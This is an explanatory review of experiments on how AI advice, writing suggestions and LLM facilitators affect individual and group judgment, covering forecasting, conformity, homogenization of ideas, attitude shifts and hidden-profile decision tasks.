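The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and one ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

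A contest with current human forecasts gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. These bots are more elaborate than the chatbots that most people consult, but in November 2026 *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialized ones.

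An AI adviser as accurate as the best human forecasters would help nearly everyone who used it, and in the shared-adviser model it could also improve many crowd estimates. But accuracy on forecasting tournament questions may not carry over to questions like whom to hire, where nobody publicly tracks how accurate the judgments are.

### People often adopt the AI's mistakes

When a model is usually right, people who follow it may be showing either good judgment or blind trust. To separate the two, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions that their AI, an LLM called Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some participants could consult the AI, and everyone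 could decline to answer.

When participants weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for those with access to it. AI users were also more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 versus 29.6 without AI in the one experiment that measured confidence. Since people with AI access gave fewer correct answers overall, some of them must have missed questions they would have gotten right without it.

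People with AI also rarely said "I don't know." In the third study, people without AI declined to answer 32% of the questions and got 28% right, which leaves 40% wrong. People with AI declined 2% and got 11% right, which leaves 87% wrong.

This matters for groups because a member who admits ignorance leaves the question to those who know more. In a quiz team of five people like these working without AI, one or two would know the answer to an average question, one or two would decline to answer, and two would be wrong, probably in different ways. With AI, more than four would be wrong on average, and most of them would probably have given the AI's answer. Anyone who still had the right answer would face a confident and nearly unanimous majority. Marcoccia and colleagues tested people alone, so their results show what members would bring to a discussion, but not how it would end.

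Financial incentives made people with AI a little more accurate. In three of the studies, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. Among people with AI, the incentive raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17% in one study, from 11% to 16% in another and from 7% to 14% in the third. Where people could choose whether to consult the AI, those with money at stake consulted it less often. Among people with the incentive, those with AI still did much worse than those without it, who got 27% to 33% right. Those with AI also declined at most 8% of the questions, compared with 21% to 41% for people without AI. The results were much the same when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

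These numbers show how people respond when an AI is wrong, but they don't measure how much harm AI does on typical questions. The researchers deliberately used a weak model. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. The questions were also unusual because people had little knowledge of their own to help them answer. People judging news stories in the experiment that Lu and colleagues reanalyzed were much less ready to follow the AI, perhaps because a headline leaves most people with some feeling about whether it is true, whereas few people remember the color of a cartoon turtle.

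AI can also influence people's views about right and wrong, which may be firmer than their other views. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group answered without any influence. Another joined a video call with six people who were secretly working with the experimenters. Two more groups heard recordings of a robotic voice that they believed was an AI. One of these groups heard only answers, while the other also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the human majority or supposed AI gave an answer that went against common moral views.

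The researchers measured how far participants' final answers were from those expected if they conformed, so lower scores mean more conformity. The average was 1.12 for people facing the human majority, 1.23 for those who heard the AI's reasons and 1.56 for those who heard only its answers. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, but each group had only about 40 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

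Participants also wrote each answer on a private form. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from what the same person wrote. With the AI that gave reasons, only 2.6% did. People often went along with the human majority in public while keeping their own view, but those who followed the AI seem to have believed the answers they gave. A secret ballot could therefore prevent much of the conformity that comes from social pressure, but it would do little about agreement that comes from AI. We can't tell from the experiment whether people find an AI's reasons more convincing than a person's, because the human majority never gave any.

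*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared how groups and individuals used an AI model's recommendations to assess whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. When groups overturned a wrong recommendation, they were more confident than individuals who did the same. Groups were also fairer by one standard, that decisions should be equally accurate for different groups of defendants.

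The extra reliance is the more worrying result. It may resemble what happens in the hidden profile task, where groups spend most of their time on facts that everyone knows. Members can easily bring up and agree on a recommendation they have all seen, but may never discuss a doubt that only one of them has.

### The crowd estimate has not clearly suffered

People can adopt some of an AI's errors and still produce a better crowd estimate, if its advice corrects more errors than it adds. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) measured individual and crowd accuracy in a randomized experiment. They had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with the help of an LLM. They told one assistant to follow good forecasting practice and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates, which are how often similar events have happened. A control group used a weaker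 model that gave no numerical forecasts.

Both of the stronger assistants made individual forecasts more accurate, by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. The size of the gain depends heavily on one question with extreme results. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the deliberately flawed one by 29%. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the advice hurt the crowd estimate by making forecasts less diverse.

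This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker for crowds than for individuals. The individual result rests on nearly 6,000 forecasts, while the crowd result rests on the average forecasts for just six questions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of crowd accuracy. The control group also had an AI, though a weaker one, so the experiment doesn't show how either crowd would have done without AI.

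Spiro looked for an effect outside the laboratory. ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 quickly made LLMs widely available, and 179 of the Metaculus questions were open both before and after it. For each question, Spiro took the last community forecast before November 2022 and the first after the start of February 2023. If forecasters had begun to follow LLMs, the community forecast should have moved toward the models' forecasts between those dates.

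It did move that way, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models can both approach the truth separately, in which case the community would move toward the models even if nobody consulted them. A regression can separate the two explanations:

change in community forecast = a + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The coefficient β₁ measures movement toward the truth, and β₂ measures any additional movement toward the models. The estimate of β₂ was 0.023, so when the models' forecast was 10 points above the community's, the community moved about 0.2 points closer to it than its movement toward the truth would predict. This estimate is not distinguishable from zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the data are also compatible with the community closing about 7% of the gap.

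The test could easily have missed a real effect. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. Spiro calculates that a proper test would need about 500 questions. The forecasters were also experienced and had public track records, so they may be among the least likely to copy an AI. The community forecast is a median, so it would hardly move if only a few forecasters copied an AI.

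Three months may also have been too short for habits to change, and the regression used forecasts from 2025 models, which might not have matched ChatGPT's answers in early 2023. The result therefore offers little reassurance about people who use much better models today, often with less experience and no public score to protect.

### Models may have learned their biases from people

The shared-adviser model showed that advice helps a crowd less if the AI has the same bias as the crowd. To see whether this is so, Spiro sorted questions by topic and compared the average bias of the three models with that of the Metaculus community. A positive number means that forecasts were too high, in percentage points:

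| Topic | Questions before / after ChatGPT | Models' bias | Community's bias before | Community's bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

Before ChatGPT's launch, the community's biases already correlated with the models' at 0.87 across the five topics. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text. After the launch, the correlation fell to −0.28, whereas it should have risen if people had started copying the models.

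Both correlations are based on only five pairs of numbers. The correlation of 0.87 before ChatGPT narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the change between the two periods is far from significant. Excluding technology, which had just 16 questions in the earlier period, lowers the 0.87 to about 0.55.

Luck may also have produced some of the pattern. The models and the community forecast the same events, so if unusually few of the technology events happened, both would look too optimistic about technology. Most of the questions come from the earlier period, so the models' averages share many more outcomes with the community's earlier averages than with its later ones. That could make the biases look similar before ChatGPT and different afterward, even if nobody had changed how they forecast.

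It is still plausible that models inherit human biases. The 15 small models that estimated quantities all guessed too high for small numbers and too low for large ones, and psychologists have long known that people's judgments of size have a similar bias toward the middle. If a hiring panel tends to overrate confident speakers, an AI that learned from other people's hiring advice might overrate them too. The panelists would then hear their own mistake from a source that seems independent, and would probably become more certain of their judgment.

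## Do AI-suggested words and ideas narrow the range of views?

An AI can influence a group without answering its question, by supplying the words people use or the ideas they start from. Suppose the three hiring panelists each use an LLM to help write notes on a candidate. All three notes might praise "a collaborative problem-solver", though one panelist means someone who settles disputes and another means someone who asks for help. Only their wording has become more alike. If all three notes propose the same sample task for testing the candidate, the panelists' ideas have converged too, but their positions have converged only if they are closer to agreeing on whom to hire.

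Similar wording does little harm by itself, but similar ideas can do more, because a group can't choose an option that nobody raises. Convergence in positions is the most direct loss of viewpoint diversity. Researchers call all three "homogenization", so it helps to check which one a study measured.

### An AI's wording lingers in later conversation

People pick up each other's words in conversation, and they do the same with AI. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) tested whether people also use an AI's words later, when they talk to other people. They asked 97 people at a US university to answer five customer complaints with ChatGPT's help. They instructed the chatbot to be warm and empathetic with some participants, and to be formal and follow company guidelines with others. Each participant then talked face to face for about five minutes with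 an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. The interviewer asked, for example, what approach a customer service team should agree on.

People who have done the same task will share some vocabulary anyway, so the researchers compared what each participant said with the words that the participant's own chatbot had used and with those that the other version had used with somebody else. "Sorry", for instance, appeared in conversations with 35 users of the warm chatbot and three users of the formal one. On average, each utterance in the interviews contained 3.00 words from the participant's own chatbot and 2.79 from the other version, a small but statistically significant difference. In a regression that controlled for utterance length and differences between speakers, exposure to a word made people 16% more likely to use it.

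Riedl and colleagues describe this as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, but the raw difference is much smaller, at about one extra word in every five utterances. Everyone in the experiment used an AI, so the results can't show whether they spoke more alike than they would have without one. Two people who had used different versions of the chatbot would have sounded slightly less alike.

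In a second experiment, 20 teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a video call trying to work out what made certain treasure chests cursed. At fixed intervals they heard recorded messages from a "Puzzle Master" that the researchers presented as an AI. Some teams heard useful hints and others heard irrelevant or misleading ones, in either a human or a robotic voice. After the voice named a curse, the share of the teams' mentions of that curse that used the name rose by about 15 percentage points with a helpful human voice, 11 with an unhelpful human voice, 6 with a helpful robotic voice, and not at all with an unhelpful robotic voice. There were only five teams of each kind, so these numbers are rough.

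Teams also talked more about whatever the AI voice had just mentioned. This probably matters more than the vocabulary, because it leaves less time for other topics. In the hidden profile task, groups already talk too much about what everyone knows, and an AI that keeps bringing up familiar facts could make that worse. The AI influenced teams even though 77% of participants did not regard it as a member of the team.

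Neither experiment included people who worked without an AI, but another one did. In it, 118 people from India and the United States did writing tasks with and without AI suggestions, and the suggestions led the Indian participants to write in a more Western style. The US National Science Foundation's repository describes this experiment alongside *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. In another experiment described in the same entry, 200 people wrote self-introductions with help from a model that favored certain topics, such as work or hospitality. The results suggest that this bias affected what people chose to say about themselves, not just their wording.

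### People who take ideas from AI produce more similar work

The best-known early experiment on ideas is Doshi and Hauser's (2024) *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. In it, 293 people in the UK each wrote an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some wrote without AI, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Writers couldn't copy and paste the ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

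The raters scored stories by writers with access to five AI-suggested ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people writing alone. Usefulness here meant roughly how publishable a story was and how well it suited its audience. The least creative writers, as measured by a word test beforehand, gained the most, and the most creative gained almost nothing.

But the stories with AI ideas were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser scored how close each story was in meaning to the average of the other stories written under the same conditions. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points for writers offered one idea and by 0.72 for those offered five. These increases are larger than they look, because two stories on the same subject nearly always get a high score. The unaided stories averaged about 90 and their scores differed by at most 8.1 points,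 so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Offering writers five ideas instead of one didn't clearly make the stories more varied. Asking different models might not have helped much either, since their answers also tend to resemble one another.

Each writer therefore had a reason to use AI, even though the collection became less varied. This conflict is much like the one in the shared-adviser model. However, reduced variety among stories doesn't mean reduced accuracy, and nobody in this experiment had to choose among the stories or combine them. The similarity score is also based on each story's whole text, so it can't fully separate shared ideas from shared style.

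The result depends on what kind of ideas the AI offers. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports a modified version of the experiment in which the ideas came from an AI taking on a range of personas. These ideas did not make the stories significantly more alike. With only 97 stories, the study could have missed a small effect, but the 95% confidence interval for writers with one idea runs from about −1.5 to +0.5 points, which excludes Doshi and Hauser's estimate of 0.87. The paper claims in a heading that collective diversity increased, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data support only the weaker conclusion that the loss of diversity disappeared.

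De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with AI and people working alone. On average, AI made people's output more alike by a small but statistically significant amount. In a conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), they put the effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen piece of AI-assisted work would be more similar to its peers than a piece of unaided work is to its own about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

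Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the homogenizing effect was strongest when people had to propose solutions to a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation. It was weaker for open-ended exercises like listing uses for a paperclip. This is a concern for deliberation, which usually addresses a defined problem. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI, and that published essays and artworks have become more uniform since AI tools spread. Both findings rest on only a few studies.

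Another review, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel's *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a much larger effect. Across 28 studies with 8,214 participants, it estimated that working with AI reduced the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. By the same calculation as before, AI-assisted work would be more similar than unassisted work about 73% of the time. Both reviews found that AI makes ideas more alike, but they differ on whether the effect is small or large. De Rooij and Biskjaer's smaller estimate seems safer to use because their review is newer and deals only with this question, whereas Holzner and colleagues also examined how creative people are with AI.

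Varied wording can hide similar ideas. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that LLMs make the wording of texts more diverse but their ideas more alike. To test this, they compared personal statements that 372,793 college applicants wrote before or after LLMs became available. They conclude that varied language has become a weaker sign of varied ideas. If they are right, the hiring panel could read three differently worded notes and not notice that they all make the same point.

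### AI can still widen a single discussion

In nearly all of this research on ideas, people worked separately. Experiments that add AI to a live discussion often find that it widens the range of ideas. *Cueing the Crowd* (Rayan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025; cited in *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups*, 2026) tested LLM-generated prompts during meetings. The prompts increased the range of topics that people's ideas covered, in more than one meeting format. The approach grew out of *Exploring the Potential for Generative AI-based Conversational Cues for Real-Time Collaborative Ideation*, an earlier study by Rayan, Kanetkar and colleagues in which a hidden experimenter listened to pairs of people brainstorming.

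AI can broaden the range of arguments in the same way. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), small groups spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. In some groups, a bot regularly added arguments that nobody had made yet. These discussions covered a wider range of arguments than those without the bot, even when participants knew it was an AI. The second of the paper's two experiments had 2,611 participants, so this is fairly strong evidence. But the researchers designed the bot to look for missing arguments, which an ordinary writing assistant doesn't do.

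AI may broaden what people write even without contributing original ideas. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students posted in nine online discussion threads over four days. Some discussions involved only people, while others included AI participants, which were either generic or played characters with particular backgrounds. The average similarity between posts written by people was 0.40 without AI and 0.30 to 0.31 with it, so their posts were more varied when AI took part.

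The AI participants were not especially original. When Chakraborty and colleagues simulated discussions among AI agents, similarity averaged 0.54 for generic agents and 0.46 for those playing characters, compared with 0.23 for real discussions on Reddit. The AI may have helped mainly by replying. In the discussions without AI, 63% of students got no reply, compared with 21% to 27% in those with AI. Students who get no reply have little reason to go beyond the opening question, which everyone else is answering too, but a question back may prompt them to bring up something new. The posts could also have become more varied because people wandered off topic. Nine threads is a small sample, so a replication would be useful.

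These findings are compatible with Doshi and Hauser's, because an AI can widen every discussion while making the discussions more alike. Suppose ten hiring panels each think of three selection criteria, with no overlap between panels, for a total of 30. An LLM then suggests the same two new criteria to every panel, and each panel adds them and drops one of its own. Every panel now considers four criteria instead of three, but the ten panels together consider only 22. A researcher who studied each panel separately would see that AI broadened the discussion but miss that the panels had become more alike.

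Which of these matters more depends on who makes the decision. A panel that decides alone benefits from the fourth criterion and loses little if other panels consider it too. But an organization that wants to learn from many groups loses some of the differences between them, which in Buenos Aires helped make averaging the groups' answers so effective.

### Is a balanced proposal integration or sameness?

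*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a kind of convergence that looks desirable. The researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work on real product problems either alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. People working alone with AI performed as well as teams without it.

Without AI, technical staff mostly proposed technical solutions and commercial staff mostly proposed commercial ones. With AI, both groups proposed solutions that balanced technical and commercial considerations. The groups' proposals therefore differed less, as they would under homogenization.

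This could reasonably be called integration. A product is useful to a company only if the company can both make and sell it. An engineer whose proposal covers pricing and customers has considered things that engineers tend to neglect, which is what companies hope for when they have the two professions talk to each other.

The argument for calling it sameness is that disagreement between professions is informative. A manager who asks an engineer and a marketer for proposals may now get two balanced documents instead of two sharply contrasting ones. The balance may also be shallower than it looks. An engineer can learn from an LLM what marketers generally consider, but probably not that a particular retailer turned down a similar product last year. If only the marketer knows that, the company still needs to ask the marketer.

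The main question is whether the proposals contained different ideas. The measure of balance can't show this because it only places each proposal on a single scale from technical to commercial. Ten proposals in the middle of that scale could describe ten different products or the same product ten times. The result therefore shows that individual proposals combined technical and commercial content, but not how similar the proposals were to each other. The reviews suggest they were probably somewhat similar, especially since the staff were solving defined problems.

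The larger risk may come from how managers respond to the finding. If one person with AI does as well as a pair without it, a company might stop pairing people up. Its proposals would still be balanced, but the people writing them would no longer hear what only their colleagues know.

### Slanted suggestions can shift positions

Experiments by Mor Naaman's group at Cornell measured positions directly, unlike the work on stories and product ideas. The researchers gave people writing assistants that favored one side of an issue. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes the first experiment, with more than 1,500 people. A slanted assistant made them about twice as likely to write in agreement with it, and most didn't notice the bias.

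The group then ran two more experiments with a total of 2,582 people. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's own attitudes moved toward the AI's position. In the first of these experiments, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some received autocomplete suggestions that favored testing, which they could accept with the tab key. Afterwards, their attitudes were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without help.

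A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their attitudes shifted less than those of the autocomplete group. Exposure to new arguments therefore can't explain the whole shift. Writing with the suggestions must have added to it, perhaps because people adjust their views to fit what they write. Yet attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions.

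In the other experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could see how much each person's opinion changed. Those with the slanted assistant moved toward its position, and those without it didn't move. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference.

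It is less clear that these shifts narrow the range of positions, because a group's average can move without its members becoming more alike. Suppose three people rate a policy 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and an assistant argues for a 5. If each person moves up half a point, they end at 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and the range is still two points. If each instead moves a quarter of the way toward 5, they end at 2.75, 3.5 and 4.25, and the range shrinks to 1.5 points. The average rises by half a point in both cases, so the average shifts in the experiments show that AI influenced people's positions, but not necessarily that it made them more alike. If different groups used assistants with opposite slants, those groups could move further apart.

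The researchers also chose the slant, and an ordinary assistant may have a weaker one. The warnings' failure is still a concern, since a group that knows its assistant is biased might think it has dealt with the problem.

### Suggested messages changed who talked to whom

People in the autocomplete experiments wrote alone. *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) examines suggested messages in live discussions where people could choose whom to talk to. The researchers recruited 557 people in the United States for 60 online sessions of 6 to 15 participants. Before each session, participants rated their agreement with seven political statements from −3 to +3, and the researchers picked the statement that divided them most, such as one on whether immigration requirements should be stricter.

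Participants began in groups of two to four and discussed the statement for three minutes. They then had one minute to stay, join another group or start a new one. They could read the other groups' conversations but couldn't see anyone's ratings. After four rounds of discussion, they chose a final group. They never had to reach agreement.

In 20 sessions, participants wrote all their own messages. In the other 40, GPT-4o suggested messages that they could send with one click, edit or ignore. Half of these 40 sessions used "individual assistance", which expressed the participant's own stance firmly, even if it was divisive. The other half used "relational assistance", which also took account of other members' views and tried to acknowledge their points or find common ground.

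The main outcome was how strongly people clustered by opinion. A score of 1 means that people share a group only with those who have the same stance, and 0 means that they mix at random. With relational assistance, the score fell by an average of 0.135 over the session, a significant difference from the sessions without AI. With individual assistance, clustering didn't differ significantly from those sessions, but the groups' average stances moved further apart. The table shows the estimated change per round in this and two other measures:

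| Change per round | No AI | Individual assistance | Relational assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering by stance (scale from −1 to 1) | +0.017 | +0.007 | −0.039 |
| Distance between groups' average stances (points) | +0.11 | +0.29 | +0.05 |
| Distance between members of the same group (points) | −0.03 | −0.08 | +0.04 |

Only two differences from the sessions without AI are statistically significant. Clustering fell under relational assistance, and the distance between groups grew under individual assistance. The paper's abstract says that individual assistance increased clustering by stance, and its results section says that groups became more uniform internally, but the numbers don't clearly support either claim.

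Groups could grow further apart without more clustering, probably because people with individual assistance tended to gather in one large group while a few drifted away. If two people with extreme views leave a mixed group of ten, the two groups' average views can be far apart even though most participants are still talking to people who disagree with them.

Participants changed their own stance in only 6.4% of cases. The range of opinion in each session therefore stayed almost the same, but the share of it that each person encountered changed. For example, suppose four people at +2 and four at −2 are split into two groups of four. If each group has two people from each side, both groups have an average stance of 0, and everyone hears from the other side. If people then regroup by opinion, the group averages are four points apart and nobody hears any disagreement, yet a survey of all eight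 would give the same results as before.

Tone seems to explain the effect of relational assistance. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean more positive language, participants' messages averaged 0.25 with relational assistance and 0.11 without AI. Even the messages they wrote themselves became more positive. About a third of participants changed groups after each round whatever kind of help they had, so relational assistance must have affected where people went rather than how often they moved. Huq and colleagues found that sending many messages was associated with more clustering by stance, but this association was weaker when the messages were positive. They randomly assigned the type of assistance but not the tone of the messages, so the role of tone is less certain than the effect itself.

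The AI also supplied 45% of all messages under individual assistance and 37% under relational assistance, and participants sent about 96% of the suggestions they used without changing a word. They sent more messages in total than people without AI, but wrote about 24% fewer themselves. Those who relied on the suggestions most also sent the most messages. If talkative members have extra influence, as they seem to in ordinary discussions, some of that influence went to the people who used the most suggestions.

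Mixed groups are useful only if their members say what they disagree about, and relational assistance may have hindered that. In one example, the AI helped someone who opposed stricter immigration requirements write to a group that mostly supported them. It suggested agreeing that children's safety was key before defending support for migrants. When the same person was in a group that shared their view, the AI's suggested message still mentioned balancing empathy with "robust safety measures". Someone reading these messages might think the sender was a moderate.

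Huq and colleagues acknowledge that a positive style might mask real disagreement. They measured the tone of the messages, not the positions expressed, so the range of views people voiced could have narrowed even as their groups became more mixed. In a casual political chat, that may be acceptable if it keeps people in the same conversation. On a hiring panel, the one member with a serious objection to a candidate could send a friendly message that the others read as support.

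## Do AI facilitators help groups find the right answer?

An AI can soften an objection so much that a group misses it, but it can also ask a quiet member what they know. Researchers can use a hidden profile task to test whether this leads to better decisions, because they know which option is best. Two large experiments have tested LLM facilitators this way. In one, groups shared more facts but made no better decisions. In the other, the share of groups that chose correctly rose from about a third to more than half.

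Neither AI was told which option was best. The researchers wanted both to intervene only in the process of the discussion, not its content. In principle, such an AI avoids the main danger of a shared adviser because it has no answer of its own for members to copy.

### Groups shared more facts but chose no better

In the sporting event experiment, Alsobay and colleagues had each group of five choose among three fictional cities. There were 30 facts, ten per city, and each member saw 14 or 15 of them. If you add a point for every fact in a city's favor and subtract one for every fact against it, the full set gives Eldoron 6 points, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the researchers gave each member a selection in which Myloria came first, with 3 points to Eldoron's 1 or 2, so all five had reason to start out favoring the wrong city.

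Each group discussed the choice by text chat for ten minutes. The LLM facilitator, GPT-4o, posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it. Its instructions were to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. The human facilitators, who were ordinary participants, had the same instructions.

Groups with the LLM mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. They didn't send more messages, so they must have shared more facts per message. Much of the gain came from people who would otherwise have contributed little. The LLM addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, who may have felt awkward about singling people out. Some participants did find being singled out uncomfortable, and one said "it made me feel a bit pressured".

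The additional facts did not lead to better decisions:

| Share of groups in which... | No help | Written reminder | Human facilitator | LLM facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every member shared at least one fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| the facts mentioned favored the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| the majority chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance, but a big benefit from the LLM is unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for its effect, compared with no help, runs from about 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better.

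The result was disappointing partly because the additional facts did little to show that Eldoron was the best city. If every group had added up the points for the facts its members mentioned, 63% of the LLM groups would have chosen Eldoron, barely more than the 60% of groups without help that would have done so. The LLM groups spread their attention more evenly over the three cities, so some of the additional facts probably favored the other two.

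Groups also made poor use of the facts they had. At least 40% of the LLM groups mentioned facts that favored Eldoron on balance and still chose another city. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that in the choice between Myloria and Eldoron, a point for Myloria had 86% more weight than a point for Eldoron. People may have kept favoring the city they liked at the start.

Choosing Myloria was not necessarily a mistake. Nobody told the participants that every fact counted equally, and a group could reasonably care more about Myloria's eager volunteers than Eldoron's comfortable breezes. The experiment also had no groups whose members all saw every fact, so we can't tell how many such groups would have chosen Eldoron.

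### An AI that decided when to step in

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 414 people in 138 groups of three choose among three candidates for a faculty job. Each candidate had ratings of average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding. Everyone could see four of the attributes, and each member alone could see two more. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. The table shows how many of these each member could see before the discussion:

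| Who sees them | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Participant 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Participant 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three, once pooled | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member had reason to prefer a different candidate. Participant 1 favored A, the right choice, but all three members could point to a candidate with three exceptional ratings, so they could establish that A was best only by pooling what they knew.

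A third of the groups had no AI. Another third had a shared facilitator that wrote to the whole group, and in the rest each member had a private facilitator whose messages nobody else saw. The AI could summarize the discussion, nudge a quiet member or play devil's advocate, which means arguing against the option that the group seems to favor. It worked as follows:

1. Every ten seconds, the system checked the chat for new messages from participants.
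2. If there were any, GPT-5 read the transcript and scored each of the three interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment. A summary scored higher when people were discussing several things at once or had lost track. A nudge scored higher when somebody had gone quiet or had spoken only in generalities, and a devil's advocate message when everyone agreed quickly without considering alternatives. Each scored lower if the group had just received one of the same kind.
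3. If no score was above 70, the AI stayed silent.
4. Otherwise, GPT-5 wrote a message of under 75 words for the intervention with the highest score.
5. The system then checked the chat again. If somebody had posted in the meantime, it discarded the message and started over with the latest conversation. If not, it delivered the message.

GPT-5 was given the names of the attributes, but it saw the candidates' ratings only when a member mentioned them. The shared facilitator was also told which member held private information about which attributes. That is a considerable advantage over the facilitator in the city experiment, which was told only that people might have different information.

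Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly. With private AI facilitators, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did so, and the result was the same with shared ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, with the two AI conditions combined, is about 7 to 41 percentage points.

Groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the attributes of A that members knew privately, compared with 1.7 for groups without AI. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, which is not a statistically significant increase. But they repeated public information only about half as often as groups without AI, adjusted for how much each group discussed. Participants also preferred the shared facilitator. One person with a private facilitator disliked that it "had different responses for every group member".

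The researchers excluded 48 groups, mostly because a member never cast a final vote, but don't report how many came from each condition. If the AI affected who dropped out, the comparison could be biased in either direction.

### Groups with AI agreed more often, even when wrong

Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for A, so a group that voted two to one for A counted as a failure, just like a group that voted unanimously for B. This matters because the AI made unanimity much more common. The odds of a unanimous vote were 4.11 times as high with private facilitators as without AI, and 4.75 times as high with a shared one.

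The researchers don't report how many groups agreed on a wrong candidate, but these odds ratios make it possible to work that out. With 46 groups per condition, they fit only if 23 groups were unanimous without AI, 37 with private facilitators and 38 with a shared one. Subtracting the correct groups gives the number that were unanimously wrong:

| Final vote | No AI | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
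|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Agreement alone can improve a score like this. A group split among three candidates can never count as right, but if its members settle on one of the three at random, they will be right a third of the time. An AI that merely hurried groups into agreement would appear to make them more accurate.

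The AI seems to have done better than random agreement would. There were 14 more unanimous groups with private facilitators than without AI, and 15 more with a shared one. In each case there were 11 more correct groups, whereas random agreement would have produced about five more. Unanimous groups were also right about as often with AI as without it (65% without AI, 70% with private facilitators and 68% with a shared one). The AI homogenized the final votes but did not make judgment worse.

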